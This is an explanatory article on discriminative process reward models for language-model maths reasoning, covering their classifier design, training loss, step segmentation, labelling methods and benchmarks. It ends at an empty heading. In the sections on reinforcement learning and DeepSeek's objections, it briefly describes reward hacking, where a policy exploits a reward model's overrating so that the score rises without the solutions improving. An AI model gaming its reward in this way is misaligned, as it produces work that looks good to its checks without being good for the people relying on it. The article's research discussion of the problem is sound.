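# Limitations of discriminative process reward models for LLM reasoning

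## What a discriminative process reward model is

A discriminative process reward model is a classifier that scores each step of a language model's solution to a problem between 0 and 1, with higher scores for steps that are more likely to be correct. Most research on these models concerns mathematics, where one early mistake can invalidate a long solution. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate solutions, to guide the search for a solution, and to reward a language model during reinforcement learning.

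### Policies and reward models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a maths problem, it normally writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. The model that writes the solutions is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule that picks the next action in a given situation. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the situation is the problem plus the steps so far, and the action is the next step. During training, the policy makes many attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

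If the problem has a known answer, the reward can come from a few lines of code that compare the policy's final answer with the correct one. This is called a verifiable reward. The alternative is a reward model, a second neural network trained on examples to predict how good an attempt is. After training, it needs no reference answer, so it also works on new problems and in subjects where answers are hard to check. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to use a reward model, along with the more detailed feedback it can supply.

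An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution. Its training labels are easy to produce, since a program can mark each solution right or wrong by its final answer. But a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024), doctoral-level mathematics experts checked solutions by a dozen open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a mistake on grade-school problems and 51.8% on problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection.

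A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) explains the appeal in terms of credit assignment, which means working out which steps caused a bad result. On a hard problem, most of a policy's solutions contain an error, so learning that one is wrong provides little information unless you also learn where it went wrong.

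A discriminative PRM directly outputs a score for each step. A generative PRM first generates a written check of the steps and then a final assessment in text, which takes more computation.

### Inside the classifier

For each token in its input, an ordinary language model computes a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. The last layer, called the word-prediction head, converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe building Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open PRM with seven billion parameters, from a language model tuned for maths. They replaced the word-prediction head with a small scoring head made of two linear layers. The rest of the network starts training with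 its existing weights.

The input is the problem followed by the solution, with a special marker token after each step. At each marker the scoring head turns the vector into two numbers, one for "wrong" and one for "right", and a softmax function turns those into probabilities. The probability of "right" is the step's score. Because the vector at a marker depends only on the text before it, the score for step $t$ takes in the problem $x$ and the steps $s_1$ to $s_t$ and nothing later, and a single pass over the text yields the scores of all the steps together. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write this as

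$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network with its head and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a function that squashes any number into the range between 0 and 1. (A softmax over two numbers equals the sigmoid of their difference, so the two descriptions agree.)

Training needs solutions whose steps carry labels: $y_t = 1$ for a correct step, $y_t = 0$ for a wrong one. The loss is the usual cross-entropy for a yes-or-no classifier, summed over the steps up to the first wrong one:

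$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\right]$$

$m$ is the position of the first wrong step, or of the last step if the solution is sound. The loss is large when a score is confident and wrong, and almost zero when it is confident and right. The labels can come from people, another language model, or Monte Carlo estimates. In a Monte Carlo estimate, a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the label records how often it reaches the right answer. This label may be a fraction, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also uses a cross-entropy loss to train on such labels.

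Researchers differ in how they treat the steps after the first error. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues point out that these steps may apply valid algebra to a false value, such as $x = 2$ when the true value is $x = 3$, and that it is debatable whether to call them correct. Zhang and colleagues drop those steps from the training data, and Lightman and colleagues also stop at the first error, partly to keep labelling costs down. Uesato and colleagues instead labelled every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect.

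Some PRMs do not add a new head. Lightman and colleagues kept the word-prediction head and trained the model to predict a single label token after each step. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reserved two special tokens for "has potential" and "no potential". Papers differ on how to classify such models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) classifies Lightman's model as "generative" because its score is the probability of a token, while *VeriGate* (2026) lists the same model as discriminative. The second usage is more helpful for thinking about limitations, because a model that emits one label token writes no reasoning before that label and so cannot compute anything that a classifier could not compute in a single pass.

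Pan and colleagues also suspect that the new head does harm, because switching the network from predicting words to a different task can distort what it learned and make it less robust on unfamiliar data. This is probably partly right, but the head can't be the only cause. Lightman and colleagues used label tokens instead of a new head, and they still described the move to classification as a large shift and needed low learning rates to keep training stable.

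### A worked example

The model card for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes a maths problem with a four-step solution. On Friday, neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on Sue's lawn. On Saturday they paint a third of them white, and on Sunday they add 18 more pink ones. How many more pink flamingos than white are there now? There are 12 + 18 = 30 pink and 6 white, so the answer is 24, but the solution on the card gives 30.

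| Step | What it claims | Correct? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The lawn starts with 18 pink flamingos | Yes | 1.00 |
| 2 | After the painting there are 18 pink and 6 white | No, there are 12 pink and 6 white | 0.19 |
| 3 | With 18 more there are 36 pink and 6 white | Follows from step 2, but the total is false | 0.98 |
| 4 | 36 − 6 = 30 | Follows from step 3, but the answer is false | 1.00 |

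The classifier detects the mistake in step 2 and scores that step 0.19, far below the others. The scores rise again immediately after, and the step containing the wrong answer gets the maximum score.

The training loss explains these scores. Step 2 has a true label of 0, so it contributes only $-\log(1 - 0.19)$, or about 0.21. Steps 3 and 4 contribute nothing because they come after the first error. Under Uesato's convention, which labels every later step incorrect, the 0.98 at step 3 would have added about 3.75 to the loss, and training would have pushed such scores down hard. Pan and colleagues attribute high scores after an early error to a loss that treats every step as a separate classification problem, so that the model evaluates each step in isolation. That overstates the architecture's limits, since the model's input when it scores step 3 includes steps 1 and 2. The network could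 mark step 3 down for the earlier error, but this loss did not train it to do so.

Most uses need one number for the whole solution, which means combining the four scores. Researchers have used the minimum (0.19 here), the product (about 0.19) and the last score (1.0). The solution rates poorly under the first two rules but gets the highest possible score under the third. The PRM's outputs are the same in each case, so when a PRM is blamed for approving a wrong answer, the cause may be the rule used to combine its scores.

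### What the scores are for

In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N complete solutions, and the one with the highest combined score is selected. The usual baseline is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the N solutions and uses no reward model.

Guided search uses the PRM's scores before a solution is complete. The policy proposes several candidates for the next step, the PRM scores them, and the search continues from the promising ones. In early work, this didn't always beat choosing among complete solutions. When Uesato and colleagues chose step by step at test time, their final-answer error was 1 to 2 percentage points higher.

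In reinforcement learning, the PRM's score for each step serves as the reward at the end of that step. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way and raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 77.9% to 84.1%. Training with an ORM instead raised it to 81.8%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with the PRM and to 31.3% with the ORM.

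Reinforcement learning is a much more demanding use of a PRM than selection. In best-of-N, the PRM scores a fixed set of solutions that were generated without using its scores. In training, the policy changes in whatever direction raises the score, including towards text that the PRM overrates. The reward can then rise without the solutions improving, which is called reward hacking. *VeriGate* warns against relying on PRMs as the main reward signal for this reason.

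### Origins, and two datasets

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of outcome and process labels, using GSM8K. Their annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The two kinds of label gave similar results. When a reward model helped to choose among 96 solutions per problem, the final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with an ORM and 14.1% with a PRM. Of the right answers, 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM rested on flawed reasoning, a difference well within the noise. The ORM's predictions even agreed better with the step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Flawed reasoning was more common in policies that learned from final answers alone and never trained on human-written reasoning, with at least 12.4% of their right answers resting on a faulty step.

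Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems (MATH) and far more labels. Process labels had a clear advantage this time, where the earlier comparison had found a tie. Their PRM beat both the ORM and majority voting at every value of N, and the gap widened as N grew. With 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition maths, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

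The two large models were trained on different data, so comparing them does not by itself show what the labels contributed. A smaller experiment gives better evidence. In it, the big PRM labelled solutions for small reward models that differed only in the kind of supervision. Process labels gave better results there too, at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think the scale of the labelling explains why the two kinds of supervision had performed equally well in earlier work.

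The labels from that project form PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that are valid but subtly misleading or unhelpful. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution. For most of the project, the team deliberately showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. As a result, only about 14% of the solutions end in a correct answer, although about 73% of the individual steps are correct. All the solutions come from a single policy.

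PRM800K is mainly for training, while ProcessBench, from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, is for testing. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and the task is to identify the earliest wrong step or report that the solution has no errors. At least three experts had to agree on each case, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. To evaluate a PRM, one sets a threshold, often 0.5, and reports the first step that scores below it. This rule correctly returns step 2 on the flamingo problem. The high scores on later steps don't affect the result, because only the first step below the threshold counts.

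The headline number is an F1 score. If $a$ is the accuracy on flawed solutions and $b$ the accuracy on flawless ones, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

This harmonic mean is close to the lower of the two, so a PRM cannot score well by approving everything. For example, a PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data passed 95.0% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7. Their released 7B model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, scored 83.0% and 55.2%, for an F1 of 66.3. In a September 2026 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench result, though it was trained with much more step-level supervision than the other models.

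### DeepSeek's objections

The best-known case against PRMs comes from DeepSeek, which tried them and gave up. It trained its reasoning model R1 with mainly rule-based rewards. The DeepSeek-AI team explains why in a section on unsuccessful attempts in the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

The team makes three objections. First, fine-grained steps are hard to define explicitly in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labelling may not be good enough and manual labelling does not scale. Third, using a model-based PRM in training "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline.

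This passage is milder than a verdict against PRMs, though people often cite it as one. The team says that these limitations "may hinder" the method's success. It grants that PRMs are good at reranking a policy's best responses and at assisting guided search, but says that in its own large-scale reinforcement learning the benefits were small compared with the added computation. It also says that its failures do not show that the approach can't produce good reasoning models. The passage contains no measurements, so a reader can't tell how good the PRM was, what labels it was trained on, or how quickly reward hacking began.

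The one categorical word is "inevitably", and its support is a citation to a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues. Lightman and colleagues describe that paper as a study of over-optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward model predicts which responses people prefer. If its lesson extends beyond that setting, it applies to all learned rewards, including PRMs.

### When a limitation counts as inherent

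DeepSeek's list mixes inherent limitations with implementation problems. A limitation is inherent if it would remain even with perfect step labels and ample compute. The rest are implementation problems, even if they have been hard to fix in practice.

"Perfect labels" has to mean correct labels on the solutions in a finite training set. If it meant a correct label for every solution that any policy might write, the reward model would be a lookup table, and no learned reward could have an inherent flaw. Pan and colleagues explain that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model must generalise to texts outside its training data. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, those texts become less like the training data.

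An inherent limitation of a discriminative PRM can come from its classifier form, from step scoring in general, or from learned rewards in general. Giving a score without first writing out any reasoning is a limitation of the classifier form, which a generative PRM may avoid. The need to decide where one step ends and the next begins comes with all step scoring, so generative PRMs share it. The risk that a network's prediction of correctness can be fooled applies to all learned rewards, including ORMs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains this last limitation by noting that a PRM only predicts whether a step is right, whereas a program can check it, so a PRM is open to the same gaming that verifiable rewards had removed for final answers.

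On a first pass, DeepSeek's trouble with defining steps looks like a problem for all step scoring, and reward hacking looks like a problem for all learned rewards. The difficulty of labelling is harder to classify. The test assumes perfect labels, so ordinary labelling errors are a matter of implementation. But the third step of the flamingo solution does sound arithmetic on a false total, and it isn't obvious that a correct label for it exists. If a step has no correct label, the problem is with the idea of scoring steps at all. The compute needed for retraining is not an inherent limitation, because ample compute removes it, even though computational overhead is the reason DeepSeek gives for finding PRMs not worthwhile.

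## How a solution is divided into steps

DeepSeek's first objection was that steps are hard to define. A discriminative PRM needs a definition anyway, because the marker tokens have to go somewhere and each score rates the text since the previous marker. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) formally defines a PRM as a function that takes a solution and returns a list of segments, each paired with a reward. Under this definition, an ORM is a PRM with only one segment, while the finest division makes every token its own segment. Any division between these two needs a rule for where to split the solution.

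### Bad boundaries

Most projects split solutions into steps at blank lines. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that tends to leave blank lines before and after its equations. One step reads "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" and the next step is the equation. The first step makes no claim, so it can't be right or wrong, but it still gets a label in training and a score in use. The PRM also has to score it before the equation appears.

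A step can also contain too much. For *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), annotators sorted the paragraphs of long reasoning chains, which were separated by blank lines, by the kind of thinking in them, such as deriving a result or organising information. They found one kind in 82.2% of paragraphs, two in about 16% and more in 2%. Even a paragraph with only one kind, such as pure derivation, can contain ten separate claims. In a sample of 100 chains, splitting at sentences instead raised the share of units with only one kind from 73.2% to 89.0%, but also raised the number of units per chain from 112 to 182.

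Step division also depends on how a model formats its output. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) split the outputs of four models at blank lines to track their uncertainty from step to step. This rule left between 0.0% and 14.0% of each model's chains unusable, with 0.2% for Qwen and 14.0% for Mistral. The prompt had asked for each step on its own line, and Mistral did not put blank lines between them. In one sample with 14 unusable chains, splitting at single newlines would have made all of them usable. With the blank-line rule, a PRM receives a solution without blank lines as one long step, so it unintentionally becomes an ORM.

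*LSR-Ben* (2026), a test set of logical and scientific problems, had the same trouble with solutions from many different models, so it used another language model to redo the paragraph breaks before human annotation. This changed the content of fewer than 1% of solutions. *LeTS* (2025), which rewards the steps of a policy that reasons and searches for documents, gives no step reward to badly formatted outputs because it can't divide them reliably.

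### One solution, cut twice

Four friends each buy a £12 ticket and get 25% off the total. They should pay £36, but a policy makes a mistake with the discount and answers £34. The table shows the labels its solution would get if it were divided into steps in two different ways.

| Text of the solution | Cut into two steps | Cut into four steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four tickets cost 4 × 12 = 48. | Step 1: wrong | Step 1: right |
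| The discount is | (still step 1) | Step 2: right, since it contains no error |
| 25% of 48 = 14. | (still step 1) | Step 3: wrong |
| They pay 48 − 14 = 34. | Step 2: after the first error | Step 4: after the first error |

The first error is in step 1 under the coarse cut and step 3 under the fine cut, although the text is the same. If training uses only the steps up to and including the first error, the coarse cut gives the classifier one negative example. The fine cut gives it two positive examples and one negative, but one of the positives is the phrase "The discount is", from which it learns nothing about arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, the coarse cut would penalise the correct multiplication along with the bad percentage. The fine cut would reward the policy for an empty phrase, which encourages it to write more of them.

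ProcessBench results hold only for the way ProcessBench divides solutions into steps. If a solution were divided differently, a PRM that finds the right mistake would give a different step number from the one Zheng and colleagues recorded.

Some researchers use this dependence on purpose. *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) merges neighbouring steps, relabels them, and trains on the coarse and fine versions together. In its example, the fourth and seventh of seven steps are wrong. If the steps are merged in pairs, and a pair counts as wrong when either step is wrong, the first error becomes the second of four steps. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) never merges more than two steps at a time, because a block of four might contain one positive step, two negative and one neutral, and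 it's unclear what label that block should get.

### Cutting by layout

Blank lines are the default way to separate steps, mostly because they are easy to use. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends them by pointing to PRM800K, where steps separated by newlines seemed to match what people think of as subgoals, but it notes that few studies have tested segmentation rules directly. *PACR* (2025) uses a slightly more careful rule, starting a new step at every newline or full stop and merging any fragment shorter than five tokens into the previous step. This rule would merge "The discount is" with the ticket sum before it instead of the calculation it introduces. It would leave "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" as a separate step because the phrase is too long to be merged.

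Another option is to have the policy number its steps ("Step 1", "Step 2"). According to *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026), this works poorly for models that haven't learned to write such markers at every stage. According to *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), teaching the format requires fine-tuning on examples, which DeepSeek-R1-style training skips by starting reinforcement learning directly on the base model. A numbered step also may not be a complete thought.

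Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned the policy to divide its solutions into chunks, each a complete thought. Under their rules, a chunk serves one purpose, its lines follow on from each other, and a new chunk begins when the work enters a new phase, such as going from solving an equation to checking the answer. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, divided correct solutions by these rules, and the team kept only the divisions that reproduced the original text exactly. After fine-tuning on these, the 1.5B policy wrote 6.0 chunks per solution, compared with 9.6 steps when solutions were split at blank lines. Its accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH barely changed (44.2% before, 44.7% after). This method requires retraining the policy, so solutions from someone else's model need a second model to put in the breaks, as in LSR-Ben.

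### Cutting where the policy is unsure

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, ignore layout and use the policy's own probabilities. Their measure of confidence is the probability that the policy gave to the token it actually wrote,

$$c_i = p(s_i \mid q, s_{<i})$$

where $q$ is the question, $s_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $s_{<i}$ is the text before it. They set a threshold so that 2% of tokens fall below it, and end a step at each of those tokens. The 2% comes from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which they cite for the claim that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking. There is no particular reason to expect the same figure to suit a language model.

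The resulting steps rarely follow paragraph breaks, since only 2.7% of the cuts fall on newlines. Formulas make up 3.85% of the tokens but contain 21.03% of the cuts, and another 29.00% fall on conjunctions. The appeal of this division is that a score arrives just after the policy has made an uncertain choice, such as the result of a sum.

PRPO uses entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over all the possible next tokens. If $p_{i,j}$ is the probability of the $j$-th word in the vocabulary at position $i$, then

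$$E_i = -\sum_j p_{i,j} \log p_{i,j}$$

The algorithm takes the $k$ tokens with the highest entropy, goes through them from left to right, and drops any that lies fewer than $m$ tokens after the last one it kept. Ding and colleagues set $k = 5$ and $m = 10$. Each token kept starts a new segment, whereas in AdaptiveStep a low-confidence token ends the current one. The high-entropy tokens are often words like "however" and "wait", so a segment tends to begin where the reasoning changes direction. But with $k = 5$, a solution has at most six segments, however long it is. At the experiment's limit of 2,048 tokens, segments average more than 300 tokens, so a single segment can contain many claims.

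High entropy doesn't always mark a real fork in the reasoning. *RREDCoT* (2026) points out that the policy may spread its probability over synonyms that lead to the same continuation. It proposes cutting at newlines and similar markers first, then merging the neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy until the desired number remains. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tried cutting at every token above a fixed entropy, but the steps were so short that it had to impose a minimum length of 200. It prefers cutting at blank lines because this keeps paragraphs whole.

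In both methods, the boundaries also depend on the policy. Two policies would divide the same text differently, and one policy might divide it differently at different points in its training. Ding and colleagues expect the spikes to become clearer during training, citing earlier evidence that high-entropy tokens gain entropy. Neither method works on text without token probabilities, such as a student's homework.

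### Comparisons that change the cuts

Three of these papers include an experiment that varies the cutting rule and tries to keep the rest fixed.

| Experiment | Measure | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xiong and colleagues: train a classifier | ProcessBench F1 | Blank lines 27.5, policy's own chunks 27.2 |
| Same data: train a judge that writes out its reasoning | ProcessBench F1 | Blank lines 32.4, policy's own chunks 36.1 |
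| Liu and colleagues: choose among 64 solutions, Llama-based PRM | Accuracy (%) | Low-confidence positions 90.45, random positions 90.22 |
| Same, Mistral-based PRM | Accuracy (%) | Low-confidence positions 85.82, random positions 86.96 |
| Ding and colleagues: train a 1.5B policy with PRM rewards | MATH accuracy (%) | Entropy spikes 64.4, equal lengths 29.8, random cuts 2.4 |

The StepWiser comparison is the most relevant one for discriminative PRMs, and it showed no gain in accuracy from better chunks. Scores were also close under a second labelling rule (23.9 with blank lines and 24.1 with chunks). The chunks did reduce the number of steps to label from 5.46 million to 3.46 million, which saves a lot of computation because every label takes 16 fresh completions of the solution. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of step boundaries, because the chunked solutions come from the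 fine-tuned policy and so differ in text too. ProcessBench also supplies its own steps, which differ from the chunks the classifier trained on. Only the judge that reasons in writing became more accurate with chunks. Xiong and colleagues suggest that its training, by reinforcement learning, is more sensitive to uninformative steps.

In AdaptiveStep's main result, its Llama-based PRM beat two earlier open PRMs in three of four best-of-N tests. This is weak evidence about how to divide solutions, because the three PRMs also differ in their training problems, the number of completions per label and the models that wrote the solutions. The experiment in the table is better controlled, but it changes only where an already trained PRM gives its scores. Liu and colleagues interpret the small differences as a sign that varied training positions make a PRM robust. Yet Math-Shepherd, which was trained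 with steps divided at line breaks, lost only 0.3 points when they scored it at random positions. Isolating the effect of the division would still require a PRM trained on the AdaptiveStep solutions divided at line breaks.

The effect is most dramatic in PRPO, where the policy scored 49.8% before this training and far lower after training with random or equal-length cuts. Ding and colleagues think this happens because such segments mix right and wrong reasoning, so any reward for a segment is wrong for part of it. That is probably part of the reason, but segments between entropy spikes are just as long on average and must often be mixed too. Cuts in the middle of a formula may also make the PRM's scores less reliable.

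The benefit of good cuts is much smaller than the damage from bad ones. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several solutions to the same problem, reached 61.2% with no PRM. Adding the PRM's average score to the final-answer reward, with no separate credit for each segment, raised this to 64.0%. PRPO reached 64.4%, a difference of two problems on the 500-problem test. The experiment didn't test splitting at blank lines, the rule most people would otherwise use.

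For discriminative PRMs in mathematics, there is good reason to avoid splitting solutions at arbitrary points, but little evidence that any method works better than splitting at blank lines, though some reduce labelling cost. Formatting mismatches and empty steps are implementation problems, and an inexpensive pass by another model fixes most of them.

### Scoring every token

If boundaries cause trouble, one response is to do without them. The reward model Q-RM, from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, gives every token a number $Z$. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and training raises the average $Z$ of the right answer above that of the wrong one. The modelled probability that answer $w$ is better than answer $l$ is

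$$P(w \succ l) = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} Z^w_t - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} Z^l_t\right] - \gamma\right)$$

where $N$ and $M$ are the lengths of the two answers in tokens, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Nobody has to label a step.

The pairs are labelled with the better answer, but not with the token that made it better. To get token-level judgements from them, Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal $Z$ ranks the possible next tokens in order of expected future reward. The formula above only approximates that ideal, because it drops terms that vanish if the best policy is almost deterministic and treats $\gamma$ as fixed although its true value varies from pair to pair. In their worked example, Q-RM still penalises the wrong figure of $135.

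Policies trained with Q-RM using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 52.6% accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, against 46.7% with an ORM that had the same base model and data. Four other token-level reward models, again with the same base model and data, reached only 46.7% to 48.5%, and with a simpler training algorithm all four did worse than the ORM. Scoring tokens therefore does little by itself, and most of the gain must come from how Q-RM learns its scores. Q-RM also beat a step-level PRM on MATH, 31.6% to 28.2%, but that PRM learned from PRM800K, so the two differ in data as well as granularity.

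Q-RM takes a lot of compute. The main experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter policy, with pairs drawn from 108 sampled answers per question. Q-RM kept its lead when both models had 8 billion parameters, though Chen and colleagues still recommend a large reward model. Q-RM's scores are also relative. Training fixes only the difference between two answers, so there is no natural threshold below which a token counts as wrong, yet reinforcement learning uses the scores as absolute rewards. Chen and colleagues did not test Q-RM for choosing among solutions or guiding search. The other way to score tokens, measuring each one's effect by repeated evaluation, would take thousands of evaluations per solution, which *RREDCoT* calls impractical.

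### Steps outside mathematics

Even in mathematics, some errors don't belong to a particular step. ProcessBench counts a step as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction or a misused concept, or if it leaves out a crucial condition or justification. An omission has no specific place in the text, so the annotator has to choose which step to mark as wrong.

Essays often have faults like that, such as ignoring an obvious objection or offering evidence that doesn't support a conclusion three paragraphs later. An essay is easy to divide into paragraphs, but you often can't tell whether a paragraph is correct until you have read the rest. Perfect labels and ample compute would not change this, so for essays the problem is inherent to step scoring. Token-level rewards at least remove the need to choose a unit. With the simpler training algorithm, Q-RM raised a policy's win rate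 on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, to 29.3%, against 26.4% for an ORM. The training pairs in that experiment record which answer a judge preferred.

Planning is easier to divide into steps when the policy acts as it plans. ReAct-style prompting, in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as a search, produces clearly separated steps. Zheng and colleagues list PRMs for web navigation in their survey. Each click there is a distinct step, but a wrong click may do no harm if the policy goes back. A plan that the policy has not yet acted on is harder to score, because the quality of its second step may depend on the fifth.

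Program code can be divided into lines, but these may not be the right unit either. AdaptiveStep divides solutions averaging 14.4 lines into an average of 5.69 steps, and 80% of its cuts fall in comments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policy is least sure when planning, because comments make up only 19% of the tokens. But their own breakdown shows that comments make up about 20% of the lines and 74% of the tokens, so comments' share of the cuts is only slightly higher than their share of the tokens.

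Long exploratory reasoning is the most pressing case because current reasoning models do mathematics this way. Xiong and colleagues found that splitting such a chain of reasoning at blank lines produces more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. Many of these steps are guesses, doubts or fresh starts, and some, such as "let me try x = 3", make no claim that could be false. Xiong and colleagues expect larger chunks to help, but lacked the computing power to test this. A larger chunk might contain both an error and its correction, for example when the model tries an idea, finds that it fails and drops it. Whether that chunk deserves a good score depends on whether the label is supposed to record correctness or progress.

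## What the step labels measure

A discriminative PRM learns to predict its labels, so the meaning of a high score depends on what the labels record. Human labels, Monte Carlo labels and labels from a judging language model can differ for the same step without any labeling errors, because they don't all measure the same thing.

### Human labels

Even the human labels in PRM800K record more than correctness. In the instructions that Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers, a neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, including a true claim that takes a long calculation to confirm. The labelling rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond mathematics, similarly counts a step as bad if it would take extensive effort to check. However, it accepts a step that leads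 the wrong way if the approach was a logical one to try.

A step can be correct without making progress, which caused trouble early in the PRM800K project. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), each solution grew one step at a time from steps that labellers had approved. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. If the labels had measured only correctness, these solutions would have appeared flawless. For the second phase, the team generated complete solutions in advance.

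### Monte Carlo labels

Human labelling is expensive, so Wang and colleagues used sampling instead in *Math-Shepherd*. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing it out many times. A model called the completer continues the solution $N$ times from step $t$. If $K_t$ of these continuations reach the known answer, the step's soft label is $K_t/N$. Its hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the answer and 0 otherwise.

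Math-Shepherd labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, using a 7B completer with $N = 8$ completions per step. It trained its PRM on hard labels because these fit the ordinary training code for language models. When the PRM was used to choose among 256 solutions from a 70B Llama model, accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH was 44.5%, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting.

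Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and they concede that this definition brings in some noise. The quantity that the label estimates is

$$q_t = P(\text{the completer reaches the right answer} \mid x, s_{1:t})$$

where $x$ is the problem and $s_{1:t}$ the solution so far. This probability depends on the completer, whereas the correctness of a step does not. Reinforcement learning calls $q_t$ the value of a state, and Zhang and colleagues argue that training on such labels turns a PRM into a value model, which predicts future success.

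Two hypothetical examples show how the label can be wrong. The first starts from step 2 of the flamingo solution, which incorrectly says that there are 18 pink and 6 white flamingos after the painting. Suppose five continuations accept this and answer 30, while three notice that only 12 pink flamingos are left and reach the correct answer, 24. Step 2 then gets a hard label of 1 because at least one continuation reached it.

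One problem in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, by Xie and colleagues, is to compute 2121 minus 212 in base 3. The solution first converts 2121 to 70, then correctly converts 212 to 23. Suppose all eight continuations subtract correctly but make a mistake when converting 47 back to base 3. The step that converts 212 to 23 then gets a label of 0, even though it is correct.

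| Step | Is it correct? | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "18 pink and 6 white" | No | 3 | 0.375 | 1 | False positive |
| "212 in base 3 is 23" | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | False negative |

Classifiers learn both kinds of error. Xie and colleagues trained a PRM on hard Monte Carlo labels, and it scored a correct base-3 conversion 40.3 out of 100. In another solution, it gave 88.9 to a step that wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime.

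A stronger completer would finish the base-3 problem more often, which removes false negatives, but it would also recover from more mistakes, which adds false positives. This may be why using a stronger completer helps so little. Xie and colleagues tried seven completers with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the completers' hard labels matched PRM800K's human labels on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. The 32B model, at 63.1%, did worse than the smallest. If about 73% of the steps in the tested subset are correct, as in PRM800K as a whole, labeling every step correct would have matched the human labels more often than any of the completers did.

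Agreement looks higher in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies Monte Carlo labels to writing software tests. Human reviewers changed only 46 of 450 labels, or about 10%. But they could see the existing labels as they reviewed them, which tends to increase agreement. The labelling rule was also different. It compares a step's success rate with the previous step's, so a step doesn't get a bad label just because the problem is hard.

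### Sampling noise

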